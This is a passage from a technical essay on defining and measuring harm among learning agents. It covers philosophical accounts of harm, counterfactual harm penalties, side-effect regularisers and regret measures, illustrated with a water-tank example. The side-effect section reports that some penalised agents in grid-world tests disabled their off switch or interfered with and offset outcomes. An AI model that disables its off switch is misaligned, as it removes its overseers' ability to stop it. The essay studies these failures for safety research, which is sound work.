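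*What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) defends a causal version, on which an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be worse off than before. On this version, the treatment did not harm Immerman's patient, because the illness, not the treatment, caused the decline. In another of Immerman's examples, he pushes you out of the way of a car and you skin your knee. He caused you to be worse off than you were a moment earlier, but overall he did you a favour. Zhou's account concerns harm in some respect, not harm overall, so it can allow that the push harmed your knee and saved your life.

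C's historical loss of 300 at the tank fits a very simple measure that Unruh suggests, which multiplies the size of a loss (here the drop from 7 to 4 a round) by how long it lasts. Anyone with C's records could calculate this, and the result is the same whatever B would have done. It shows that C is worse off than it used to be.

The drop of 300 does not establish that A was responsible. If A had never arrived and a drought had kept the tank empty for 100 rounds, the records would show the same drop. Zhou's causal condition deals with this, since A did empty the tank. But 300 is still not the difference A made, because C's earlier average comes from a drier period. With the better supply since then, C would have got 1,000 without A if B had stayed idle, so the historical baseline captures only half of the loss of 600. If B had learned to drain instead, C would have fallen 180 below its old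 total even without A.

Newcomers are a harder problem. If agent D starts using the tank on the day A starts draining it, D has no earlier average to compare with. Unruh's patient who has been in pain since birth poses a similar problem in philosophy, because the patient has never been better off. One could use C's history for D, but then the baseline is no longer D's own past.

An agent's past is a misleading baseline while the agent is still learning. Suppose D averaged 4 a round while it was trying things out and would soon have reached 10, but A's draining keeps it at 4. D is no worse off than before. Johansson and Risberg describe a similar human case, in which a mother drugs her recovering child so that some of his symptoms become permanent. Perry suggests, very tentatively, that blocking a recovery sets back an interest in realising a natural potential. He admits that this could easily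 become a counterfactual account. That is hard to avoid for a learner, because we can only say what potential D had by forecasting how it would have learned.

The historical baseline also understates the harm done by an agent that has already lowered another's outcomes. If A itself had caused C's earlier dry spells, C's average would still have been 7, and A's later draining would look less harmful as a result. After 100 rounds of constant draining, C's recent average is 4, so another 100 rounds would register no loss. Conversely, if A gives C extra water for a while and then stops, C is worse off than before, and a monitor that looks only at C's records would flag this as a harm. Perry would probably deny that it is one, because he thinks that merely failing to act cannot cause anything.

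### Badly off, whatever the alternative

On non-comparative accounts, to harm someone is to put them in a state that is bad in itself, regardless of any other state they were or could have been in. Unruh lists Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman among the defenders of such accounts. This approach handles the patient in pain since birth. It can also handle people who owe their existence to the act that left them badly off, and so would not have been better off without it. A similar case arises when an operator launches a new agent for a new grower at a tank that A already drains. The agent has no better past and would not otherwise have existed, but its grower may still be short of water.

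In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, Harman (2004) considers surgery the best argument for the comparative account, which says that an act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A surgeon cuts a patient open to remove a swollen appendix. The operation causes pain, but without it the patient would have suffered worse pain and died. It is natural to say that the surgeon did not harm the patient, because the patient is not worse off. A defender of the non-comparative account can answer that the pain is a harm and that saving the patient's life justifies it.

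Losses that leave someone well off are harder for the non-comparative account to handle. Unruh gives the example of a professor with a very high IQ who takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. She is still very intelligent, so she is not badly off, but she does seem to have been harmed. Shiffrin resists this kind of judgement, remarking that comparative accounts count a billionaire's accidental loss of a thousand dollars as a harm. Johansson and Risberg point to a more serious case, painless killing, which normally puts nobody in a bad state. Gardner (2014) agrees with the many philosophers who find the non-comparative account inadequate.

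At the tank, where C needs 5 a round, the threshold gives the shortfall of 100, which shows that C did not have enough. Calculating this requires neither a forecast of B's behaviour nor a record of C's past, so the threshold also works for newcomers.

As with a welfare floor, the figure does not show who caused the shortfall or whether the crop would have lived without A. C would have got 520 without A, which is just enough. If B had learned to drain five rounds sooner, C would have got 490 without A and the crop would have died anyway, but the shortfall with A would still have been 100. The size of the shortfall is also hard to interpret, because if the crop dies at any average below 5, C loses the whole crop whether it falls short by 1 a round or by 4.

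A comparison with a fixed threshold misses any loss that leaves C at or above it. If A had reduced C from 10 to 5 a round, C would have lost 500 compared with a full tank, but the shortfall would have been zero. The threshold may also change when C's grower switches crops. With a crop that needs only 3.5 a round, the shortfall becomes a surplus of 50, and with one that needs 8, the shortfall rises to 400, even though A has done the same thing.

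### Two baselines, or no concept of harm

Unruh's hybrid account combines a threshold with a historical baseline. Let $W$ be someone's welfare, $T$ a threshold and $C$ a comparative baseline (not the agent). They suffer harm if and only if

$$W < T \quad \text{or} \quad W < C$$

Unruh defends a version in which the threshold is a neutral level of welfare and the historical comparison applies only to well-being above it. Suppose the neutral level at the tank is 5. Agent C used to be 2 above it and is now 1 below, so over 100 rounds it has lost 200 in well-being and suffered 100 in ill-being. These add up to the historical loss of 300, but Unruh warns against adding harms measured from different baselines. Reporting the two numbers separately is better, since a loss of comfort and a shortage of necessities may call for different responses.

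Unruh says that this is an account of being in a harmed state, and that whether A harmed C is a separate question. This is why the historical and threshold figures did not measure responsibility, and why the hybrid account alone can't settle a complaint against A.

Erik Carlson, Johansson and Risberg object that, on the hybrid account, the mere end of a temporary benefit is a harm but death is not. Unruh defends the account against both criticisms in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* (2024). Temporary benefits are especially relevant to learners, whose rewards rise and fall as they and their neighbours experiment. If C receives 10 per round for ten lucky rounds and then returns to its usual 7, a monitor using the latest rounds as its baseline will report a harm. Averaging over a longer period would reduce these false alarms but make the monitor slower to detect real losses.

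Bradley had earlier defended the counterfactual account, but by 2012 he thought the concept of harm was too messy for serious ethical theory and should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. Beckers and colleagues start from the same complaint but respond with a more precise definition. Johansson and Risberg instead define harming someone simply as adversely affecting their well-being. They argue that this matches our judgements better than the counterfactual and causal accounts do, and that where it is unclear whether an act affects someone adversely, it is equally unclear whether the act harms them. They may be right about the concept, but their definition doesn't quantify C's loss, so anyone designing a penalty or calculating compensation still has to choose a baseline.

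Bradley's proposal is easier to follow in measurement than in law. An engineer can report how far C fell below each baseline without using the word "harm", but a court applying a rule against causing harm has to decide which of those differences the rule covers.

The accounts differ in the information they need and in how well they cope when the rest of the population keeps learning:

| Account | Information needed | Does it survive a population that keeps learning? |
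|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparative (Feinberg, Klocksiem, Feit) | What C would have got without A's act, including what A and the others would have done instead | Only with a model of how the others learn and a fixed alternative for A |
| Historical baseline (Perry, Zhou) | C's record before the act, and a causal link between the act and the drop | Partly: it needs no forecast of what others would have done, but it fails newcomers and can absorb earlier losses into the baseline |
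| Non-comparative (Shiffrin, Harman) | C's current level, a threshold, and a causal link | Yes, if the threshold stays fixed as C adapts, though it misses losses above the threshold |
| Contrastive (Northcott, Bontly) | A stated alternative to the act and to its effect | Yes as a definition, but estimating the effect of the alternative may require a forecast |
| Contextualist (Norcross) | The same, plus which alternative is salient to the speakers | Only after somebody fixes the alternative; otherwise the verdict changes with the conversation |
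| Hybrid (Unruh) | C's past well-being and a neutral level; a separate account of who caused the harm | Partly: it covers newcomers who are badly off, but may report a harm whenever a lucky spell ends |
| No concept of harm (Bradley) | Whatever the chosen measure of loss requires | There is no verdict on harm to preserve, but each measure of loss keeps its own weaknesses |

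## Writing the comparison as a formula

Training A not to harm C requires turning one of these accounts into a number that a machine can compute. Most attempts, including the formula from Richens and colleagues, start from the counterfactual comparative account. In slightly older work on side effects, researchers try to stop agents from changing more of their surroundings than their task requires. They rarely mention harm, but they also need something to compare the outcome with, and they have tested several options on simulated agents.

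### Counterfactual harm

Suppose an agent takes action $a$ and outcome $y$ follows. Write $x$ for the context, meaning whatever the action can't influence, such as a patient's medical history. The formula also needs a utility function $U$ for the affected person, a structural causal model, and a default action $\bar a$, which is the action the analyst wants to compare $a$ with. If there is a finite list of possible outcomes, the harm is

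$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $y^*$ is a possible outcome of the default action, and $P$ is the probability that the default action would have led to it, given what actually happened. The actual outcome is evidence about what would have happened otherwise. If a patient died despite a good treatment, she was probably very ill, and would probably have died without it too. The last factor is how much better off she would have been under $y^*$, or zero if she would have been no better off. The expected harm before acting is the average of $h$ over the possible outcomes.

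The benefit $b$ has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Since $\max\{0,z\} - \max\{0,-z\} = z$ for any number $z$, expected benefit minus expected harm is simply the gain in expected utility:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,x] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \bar a,x] = \mathbb{E}[b \mid a,x] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid a,x]$$

So an agent that maximises expected utility doesn't mind causing extra harm as long as it brings an equal amount of extra benefit.

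If A's default is to leave the tank alone and B is kept idle, C would certainly have got 10 in a single round instead of 4, so the harm is 6. With more than one round, the analyst has to decide whether to apply the $\max$ to each round or to the total. In the earlier variant where A leaves after 20 rounds and C has learned to use water sparingly, applying it to the total gives C a benefit of 40 and no harm. Applying it to each round gives C a harm of 120 and a benefit of 160. Using the total makes sense if a good round can make up for an earlier bad one, but not if the crop may die in round 15.

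### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%, who are allergic to it. A patient on treatment 1 dies only if she would have died untreated (probability 0.5) and the treatment has no effect on her (0.4), so 20% die. Both treatments therefore have an 80% recovery rate.

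If the default is no treatment and survival is worth 1, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies who would have lived untreated. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero because everyone who dies on it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ because half of the allergic patients would have recovered without treatment.

| Share of all patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
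|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80% | 80% |
| Recover, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have lived untreated (harm) | 0% | 10% |
| Benefit minus harm | 30% | 30% |

The 0.1 depends on the model's assumption that allergic patients are as likely as anyone else to recover untreated. A clinical trial can't check this, because no patient is both treated and untreated. From the survival rates alone, the harm could be anything from 0 (if every allergic patient would have died anyway) to 0.2 (if all of them would have lived), and the same range applies to treatment 1. Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent can use the upper end of the range when the causal model is unknown. This is cautious, but the upper end is 0.2 for both treatments, so the agent could no longer compare them by harm. Similarly, according to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*,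 watching what an AI system does gives only a range for how much harm the system itself expects to cause.

Sawant and Stensrud regard this as a serious fault, because the assumptions that would narrow the range can't be tested, even in principle. They prefer "interventionist harm", which counts a treatment as harmful if it has lower expected utility than the current standard treatment. A good trial can measure that. But under this definition the two treatments score the same, since each saves an extra 30 patients in 100. Anyone who thinks a doctor should prefer treatment 1 needs the counterfactual, and has to accept an assumption that no trial can test.

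Sawant and Stensrud give an example of three tuberculosis treatments that rank in a circle. They count how many patients do worse, whatever the size of the loss, and change the comparison treatment each time. The example is less of a problem for this formula, which uses a single fixed default and gives each treatment one number, so the treatments can't rank in a circle. This holds only while the default stays fixed, which may be hard to arrange for agents whose normal behaviour keeps changing.

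### Charging an agent for harm

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract the harm from its utility, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that they call harm aversion:

$$V(a,x,y) = U(a,x,y) - \lambda\,h(a,x,y)$$

They call $V$ the harm-penalised utility. An agent that maximises it accepts an extra unit of harm only if it brings at least $1 + \lambda$ extra units of benefit. With $\lambda = 1$, treatment 1 still scores 0.8, but treatment 2 drops to 0.7.

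This differs from making the agent averse to risk. In one example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does, or cancel the investment and give her the $80 back. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return, either raises her stake or cancels the investment, depending on how risk-averse it is. It never makes the trade, even though the trade can only help her, because it penalizes the trade for market variance that the trade doesn't change.

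A harm-averse assistant compares the result with what Alice would have got if it had left her investment alone, so the market's fluctuations cancel out. It makes the trade only if its harm aversion, $\lambda$, is above about 12. At lower values, even 10, it gambles with her money by multiplying her investment by 20, at an expected harm of about $158.

Sometimes expected harm can be greatly reduced with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied the formula to a model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with no drug as the default. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. A lower dose reduced that effect by 2% and the expected harm by 90%.

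In all these cases, the agent works for the person it might harm. A doesn't work for C, so the adapted formula is A's own reward minus $\lambda$ times the harm to C. With the earlier welfare figures, draining gives A an extra 9 a round, or 900 over 100 rounds. If A must choose between always and never draining, and its gain doesn't depend on B, then a harm to C of 600 means any $\lambda$ above 1.5 makes A stop. If the harm is only 120, because B would have learned to drain, $\lambda$ has to be above 7.5. An engineer who sets $\lambda$ at 2 based on a harm of 600, and then trains A with a simulator in which B learns, will get an agent that drains the tank every round.

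### What the theorem on factual objectives proves

Richens and colleagues prove that an engineer can't, in general, avoid this comparison by choosing a reward that gives a low score to whatever looks harmful. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. Ordinary rewards are factual, and so are scores learned from human feedback. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and strictly less expected harm. Every factual objective permits a strictly harmful action after some change in how outcomes depend on actions, even if the agent then retrains from scratch. Harm-penalised utility never permits one in any environment, provided $\lambda$ is above zero.

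Two treatments that each save 80% of patients illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose that treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0.1. In one world, all the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2. In a second world, they would all have died untreated, so its expected harm is 0. The recovery rates are the same in both worlds, so a factual objective gives each treatment the same score in both. If it favours treatment 1, it is wrong in the second world, and if it favours treatment 2, it is wrong in the first. A tie permits the more harmful treatment in both.

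The theorem assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. It also assumes that, for the default and at least two other actions, the best result of each is better than the worst result of any other. Both assumptions are fairly mild. The third assumption, that harm is counterfactual harm relative to a given default, is more contentious, because someone who prefers a historical baseline or a threshold has no reason to call the chosen action harmful.

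The theorem establishes that a bad change exists for every factual objective, but not that such a change is likely or that the extra harm would be large. The two worlds also produce identical data, so no agent could tell from outcomes alone which one it is in. An agent with harm-penalised utility chooses correctly only because it already has the right causal model. The theorem is therefore an argument for giving agents causal knowledge, and a new objective wouldn't help an agent that lacked it.

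### Harming and failing to benefit

The default action also deals with the omission problem. Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have liked. If the default is that she keeps her clubs, her action is the same as the default, and the harm is zero. Now suppose that Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs. The natural default is that she hands them over. If having the clubs is worth 1 to Bob, keeping them from him is a harm of 1. The causal model and Bob's utility function are the same in both cases, so the difference in harm comes only from the default.

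Richens and colleagues count this as a strength of their definition, and it does give the verdicts most people would expect. But whoever chooses the default must already know that a customer who has paid is owed his clubs, because this can't be derived from the formula. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default. They compare the choice to one in drug trials, where researchers have to decide whether to test a new drug against a placebo or an existing treatment.

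Richens and colleagues also prove that the default action has zero expected harm in every causal model, so an agent that takes it is never penalized for harm, whatever happens to C. Beckers and colleagues object that a standard treatment can harm a patient, and that this harm would go uncounted if the treatment were the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline, and that zero harm relative to itself does not show that the agent acted well. If a doctor follows the guidelines and gives treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction, they would compare this with no treatment and find that the doctor's action did cause harm.

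The reply is sound as a defence of the definition. But in training or a legal dispute, someone with an interest in the answer may pick the default. A's operator could say that A normally drains the tank, since it has done so in every round. With that default, C has suffered no harm, and if A ever left the tank full, that would count as a benefit to C. It therefore seems sensible to require that an agent's default not come from its own trained behaviour.

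Some cases have an obvious default that meets this requirement. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that help human experts by offering a set of possible answers. It compares an expert's accuracy with and without the system, and looks for system settings that keep the expected harm below a limit chosen by the user. The expert working alone is a natural default here, but the tank has no obvious equivalent.

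### Penalties for side effects

Research on side effects usually starts from the agent doing nothing, or from the world as the agent found it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far apart they are, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. They compare three baselines:

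- The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never done anything.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing.

An obvious choice for $d$ is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. But then any irreversible step costs the maximum, and having broken one vase, the agent may as well break a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging over all states $s$:

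$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s} \max\bigl(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\ 0\bigr)$$

$R(x;s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$. In the discounted version, it falls with each step needed. In the undiscounted version, it depends only on whether the agent can reach $s$. Attainable utility, a related measure from Turner and colleagues, averages how much the agent's ability to score on each of a set of reward functions has changed, whether up or down.

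Krakovna and colleagues tested each baseline with each measure on simple agents in grid worlds, averaging over 20 runs and scoring desired behaviour 1 and undesired behaviour 0. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. Agents without any penalty scored 0.8, but agents with the starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0. These agents removed the sushi because the starting state is out of reach once the person has eaten it, a behaviour known as interference. Agents with the other two baselines didn't interfere, because the person also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing.

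In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent received a penalty for every further step with the vase intact. Undoing your own effects like this is called offsetting. None of the agents with the stepwise baseline did it, because they received the penalty for moving the vase only once, in the same step as the reward.

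Another result is relevant to harm, which counts only losses. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised for any change in what they could reach did not disable their off switch, whereas several versions penalised only for losses did. But penalising every change also discourages improvements.

Offsetting is sometimes desirable. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase, so we want it to offset this by closing the door. The stepwise baseline gives it no reason to. But other people may have made plans around older changes, and *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) warns that undoing such changes can do severe harm.

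Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road stops steering, the car crashes, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car when the outcome is compared with that crash. The baseline could instead be an agent that hands control to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that uses this baseline, but to judge how well an agent performs rather than how much it changes the world.

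### The baselines at the water tank

Naiff and Goel point out that relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent itself can still do. This makes them poor measures of what C loses. If the tank refills every round, A can always get back to a full tank by not draining it, so undiscounted relative reachability gives A a penalty of zero while C loses 600. Krakovna and colleagues' general form for such measures allows other sources of value, so suppose the penalty is the drop in C's reward.

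With the starting-state baseline, A receives a penalty of 6 for every round in which the tank is empty, or 600 in total. It would also receive a penalty of 480 if it left the tank alone and B drained it from round 21 on. A therefore minimizes its penalty by keeping B away from the tank, which is the sushi problem again.

With the inaction baseline, A's penalty depends on whether the simulator includes B's learning. If it does, C would have got 520 without A's draining, and the penalty is 120. Krakovna and colleagues assume that the environment always responds in the same way to a given action in a given state. B's learning fits this assumption only if the state includes what B has learned so far. If the state leaves this out, B stays idle in the simulation and the penalty is 600.

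The stepwise baseline gives 600 even if the simulator includes B's learning. Suppose B learns to drain after A leaves the tank alone for any 20 rounds in a row. The baseline compares each round with what would have happened if A had held off in that round only. A single quiet round doesn't teach B to drain, so the tank would have been full, and the comparison adds 6 to A's total. A hundred such comparisons add up to 600.

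The stepwise penalty can also understate the harm. Suppose A drains the tank for 20 rounds and then stops. B would never have thought of draining it, but learns to by watching A, and drains it for the remaining 80 rounds. C gets 400 and would have got 1,000 if A had done nothing, so it loses 600. The stepwise penalty is only 120, because A does nothing after round 20 and the penalty leaves out the 480 that C loses to B's new habit.

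Krakovna and colleagues knew that the plain stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Their remedy is to simulate the future twice, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing from then on. If the simulations run to round 100, include B's learning and compare C's total rewards, the penalties come out as follows:

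| What the penalty compares A's conduct with | B learns when A holds off; A drains for 100 rounds | B learns by watching; A drains for 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 600 | 600 |
| Inaction, with B's learning | 120 | 600 |
| Stepwise inaction | 600 | 120 |
| Stepwise inaction, simulated to round 100 | 120 | 600 |

So the remedy works here, but only if the simulations are long enough. In the first case, a simulation of 20 rounds still gives 600, because B's draining doesn't show up until round 21. Naiff and Goel list choosing how long to simulate as an open difficulty, and with learning agents the simulation has to cover the time the slowest learner needs.

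The timing of the penalties is also odd. In the second case, 486 of the 600 falls on round 20, when B picks up the habit, although the 19 rounds before it were just as necessary. In the first case, A receives no penalty until round 81, because each earlier round of draining takes 6 from C immediately but delays B's draining by a round, which saves C 6 later.

These simulations assume that A will never act again, which is false. Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump without letting the agent plan its landing, and suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead. At the tank, this causes new problems. In the first case, A would go back to draining after a single pause, so B would never learn and the penalty would return to 600. In the second case, skipping any one of the 20 rounds would leave B one demonstration short. A is therefore penalized 486 for each round, and the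 penalties add up to 9,720 for a loss of 600.

Counterfactual harm has the same gap when agents act repeatedly. Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting $\lambda$ times the harm from the reward at each step of reinforcement learning, but they calculate that harm from a single step's rewards. At the tank this gives the same figures as the plain stepwise baseline, 600 and 120. They propose using it to choose treatments for depression, where the patient isn't usually competing with another learner.

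### Later work on penalties

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline for an agent meant to help others, because this baseline penalizes each effect only once and never penalizes doing nothing.

The drawback of that last property is that an agent can always escape the penalty by doing nothing, just as it can always avoid counterfactual harm by taking its default action. Lindner and colleagues expect this problem to be worst where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, since almost anything the agent does then moves the world away from the baseline. This may well be true of a population of learners. They add that gradually lowering the penalty until the agent starts to act isn't a reliable fix, because the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing damage.

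*RLVP* (2026) tested the extreme case by training agents with a penalty for breaking rules along the way and no reward for finishing the task. Success fell to zero in every run. The paper recommends letting the reward for the outcome drive the learning, giving the agent some credit for keeping the rules, and penalising it only for what it does, not for what it fails to do. That may be good advice for training, but it also chooses a default. An agent that took payment to mend a leak in the tank and left it leaking would receive no penalty, and neither would the clerk who kept Bob's golf clubs.

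## Deciding what the other agents would have done

A's penalty for the same 100 rounds of draining was 600 or 120, depending mainly on whether the simulation let B learn. None of the formulas for harm specifies whether B should learn, because each takes a model of the other agents as an input. This choice rarely comes up in a clinic, since a patient's allergy doesn't adapt to the doctor's choice of drug, but among learning agents it can largely determine how much harm is measured.

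One basic option is a fixed-response comparison, which changes one agent's conduct and keeps the others doing what they actually did. The other is an adjusted-response comparison, which makes the same change but lets the others react and learn accordingly.

### Taking A away from the tank

Both comparisons start from the actual run, in which C collects 400. For the fixed-response comparison, we set $D_A$ to 0 in every round and hold $D_B$ at its actual value, which is also 0. The tank is then always full, C collects 1,000, and the loss is 600. For the adjusted-response comparison, we set $D_A$ to 0 in every round and let B's learning equation determine $D_B$. B then drains from round 21 on, C collects 520, and the loss is 120.

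A small table of C's totals contains everything needed for both:

| | B idle | B drains from round 21 |
|---|---|---|
| A never drains | 1,000 | 520 |
| A always drains | 400 | 400 |

In general, let $a$ be A's actual conduct, $a^*$ the alternative, $b(a)$ what B does when A does $a$, and $G$ the total that C collects. Then

$$L_{\text{fixed}} = G(a^*, b(a)) - G(a, b(a))$$

$$L_{\text{adjusted}} = G(a^*, b(a^*)) - G(a, b(a))$$

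The two differ by $G(a^*, b(a)) - G(a^*, b(a^*))$. At the tank, this is 480, the amount B would have taken from C if A had left the tank alone.

A regulator who is considering removing A needs the adjusted figure, because C would gain only 120 from the removal. That figure is more doubtful as a measure of how much A harmed C. It subtracts 480 because A kept B from learning to drain the tank, although A did so only by emptying the tank first. Whether the 480 should be subtracted depends on how one treats backup causes.

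Holding B's behavior fixed doesn't always attribute more harm to A. In the variant where A drains for 20 rounds and B copies it for the remaining 80, removing A but keeping B's actual draining leaves C with 520, so the fixed-response loss is 120. If B can react to A's absence, it never learns to drain, and the loss is 600.

C also learns, so an analyst has to decide how to treat its reactions. Suppose that after 20 dry rounds C starts opening its valve only halfway. This makes no difference while the tank is empty, but with a full tank C would collect 7 a round instead of 10. If we hold C's actual moves fixed along with B's, C would have collected $20 \times 10 + 80 \times 7 = 760$ without A. The loss then shrinks from 600 to 360, and A looks less harmful because C adapted to the harm. It therefore seems best to let the affected party respond even in a fixed-response comparison, and to hold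 only third parties' moves fixed.

### External regret and policy regret

Learning theorists face the same choice when they ask how much better a learner could have done. In each round $t$ the learner plays an action $X_t$ and suffers a loss $f_t$ between 0 and 1. Since the opponent may react, the loss can depend on every action the learner has played so far. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, set two measures side by side. For a comparison with always playing a single action $y$, external regret is

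$$\max_y \ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},X_t) - f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\right]$$

and policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

External regret and policy regret differ only in the history to which the opponent reacts. External regret uses the learner's actual history, with $y$ swapped in for the current round, while policy regret uses the history that would have built up if the learner had played $y$ from the start. The two measures are equal if the opponent's behavior doesn't depend on the learner's, as when the opponent is the weather.

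Arora and colleagues hold that external regret loses much of its meaning against an opponent that reacts to the learner. It compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had by playing $y$ while the opponent kept responding to the learner's actual actions, a situation nobody could have brought about. A learner can also keep its external regret low by making the alternatives worse instead of choosing well. Suppose one action provokes the opponent into giving every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that repeats this action forever suffers almost the maximum loss, but its external regret stops growing because every alternative looks just as bad.

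Policy regret avoids this but is harder to keep low. We want it to be sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so that the average per round goes to zero. Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every opponent that reacts. Their proof uses an opponent that bases all later losses on the learner's first move. If the learner opens with some action $y$ with probability $p > 0$, the opponent sets the loss to 0 in the first round. In every later round, the loss is 1 if the learner opened with $y$ and 0 if it did not, whatever it plays later. The learner's expected loss is $p(T-1)$, while always playing some other action would have given a loss of 0, so policy regret grows in proportion to $T$. External regret is zero because no other action in any round would have had a lower loss in that round.

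Limiting the opponent's memory makes sublinear policy regret possible again. Suppose the loss depends only on the current action and the previous $m$. The learner can then divide the game into batches of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ greater than $m$, and repeat one action throughout each batch. It treats the average loss in a batch as the result of a single round. Only the first $m$ rounds of a batch still reflect what the learner did before. If the original algorithm has external regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the batched version has policy regret of at most

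$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

With a fixed number of actions and a well-chosen $\tau$, this grows like $T^{2/3}$, compared with $T^{1/2}$ for the external regret of the original algorithm.

The guarantee is useful only in long games. Suppose B drains in any round that follows 20 rounds without draining by A, and stops as soon as A drains again, so that $m$ is 20. With batches of 25, a game of 100 rounds has only four batches, and the middle term alone is 80, when policy regret can't exceed 100 anyway. An evaluator who occasionally pauses A to see how B reacts has a similar difficulty. B would stay idle during any pause of 20 rounds or fewer, which would suggest that A makes C lose 6 a round indefinitely. If B's behavior depended on what A did in the first round, no later pause in the same run would reveal it.

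### When the two regrets conflict

A learner with low policy regret can still have high external regret, even though policy regret takes more into account. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that, against some opponents, every sequence of play with sublinear regret of one kind has linear regret of the other.

The proof uses a learner with two actions, 0 and 1. If it has played 1 in both of the last two rounds, it gets ½ for playing 1 and 1 for playing 0. Otherwise it gets nothing. Always playing 1 earns about 50 over 100 rounds, which is the best the learner can do, so it has no policy regret. But with the history held fixed, playing 0 would have earned 1 in nearly every round, or about 100 in total, so its external regret is also about 50. If the learner had played 0 throughout, it would have earned nothing. Repeating the pattern 1, 1, 0 removes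 the external regret, because the learner then gets the higher payoff whenever it is available. This earns only about 33, so the policy regret is about 17 and grows with the length of the game.

The conflict disappears when two players with their own interests both use stable learning algorithms that keep external regret sublinear. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last few moves shifts its choices very little in total over the whole game. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that two standard algorithms, Exp3 and multiplicative weights, are stable. B at the tank is not, because 20 quiet rounds turn it from idle to draining all the time.

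*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) argues that stability is too strong a condition, since it comes close to assuming that opponents don't respond to recent events. Its measure, Repeated Policy Regret, also compares the learner with better alternatives than a single action repeated forever. The alternative can be a strategy that responds to the history of play and changes over time.

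The motivating example is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any round by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate. Two players who always defect get 0.2 each per round. Two who play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, get 0.6 each. Yet tit-for-tat has linear external regret, because external regret holds the other player's cooperation fixed. Under that assumption, defecting every time would have scored higher, even though the other player would have retaliated. If both players minimise external regret, their average play therefore ends up at mutual defection. Tit-for-tat's Repeated Policy Regret, however, is sublinear.

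Liu and colleagues prove that this regret can be sublinear only if the alternative strategy changes slowly and both it and the opponents have imperfect recall. Limiting memory to a fixed number of rounds isn't enough, because a player that remembers only one round can still preserve information about an early event by encoding it in its own moves each round. Their algorithms assume instead that the influence of old events fades exponentially.

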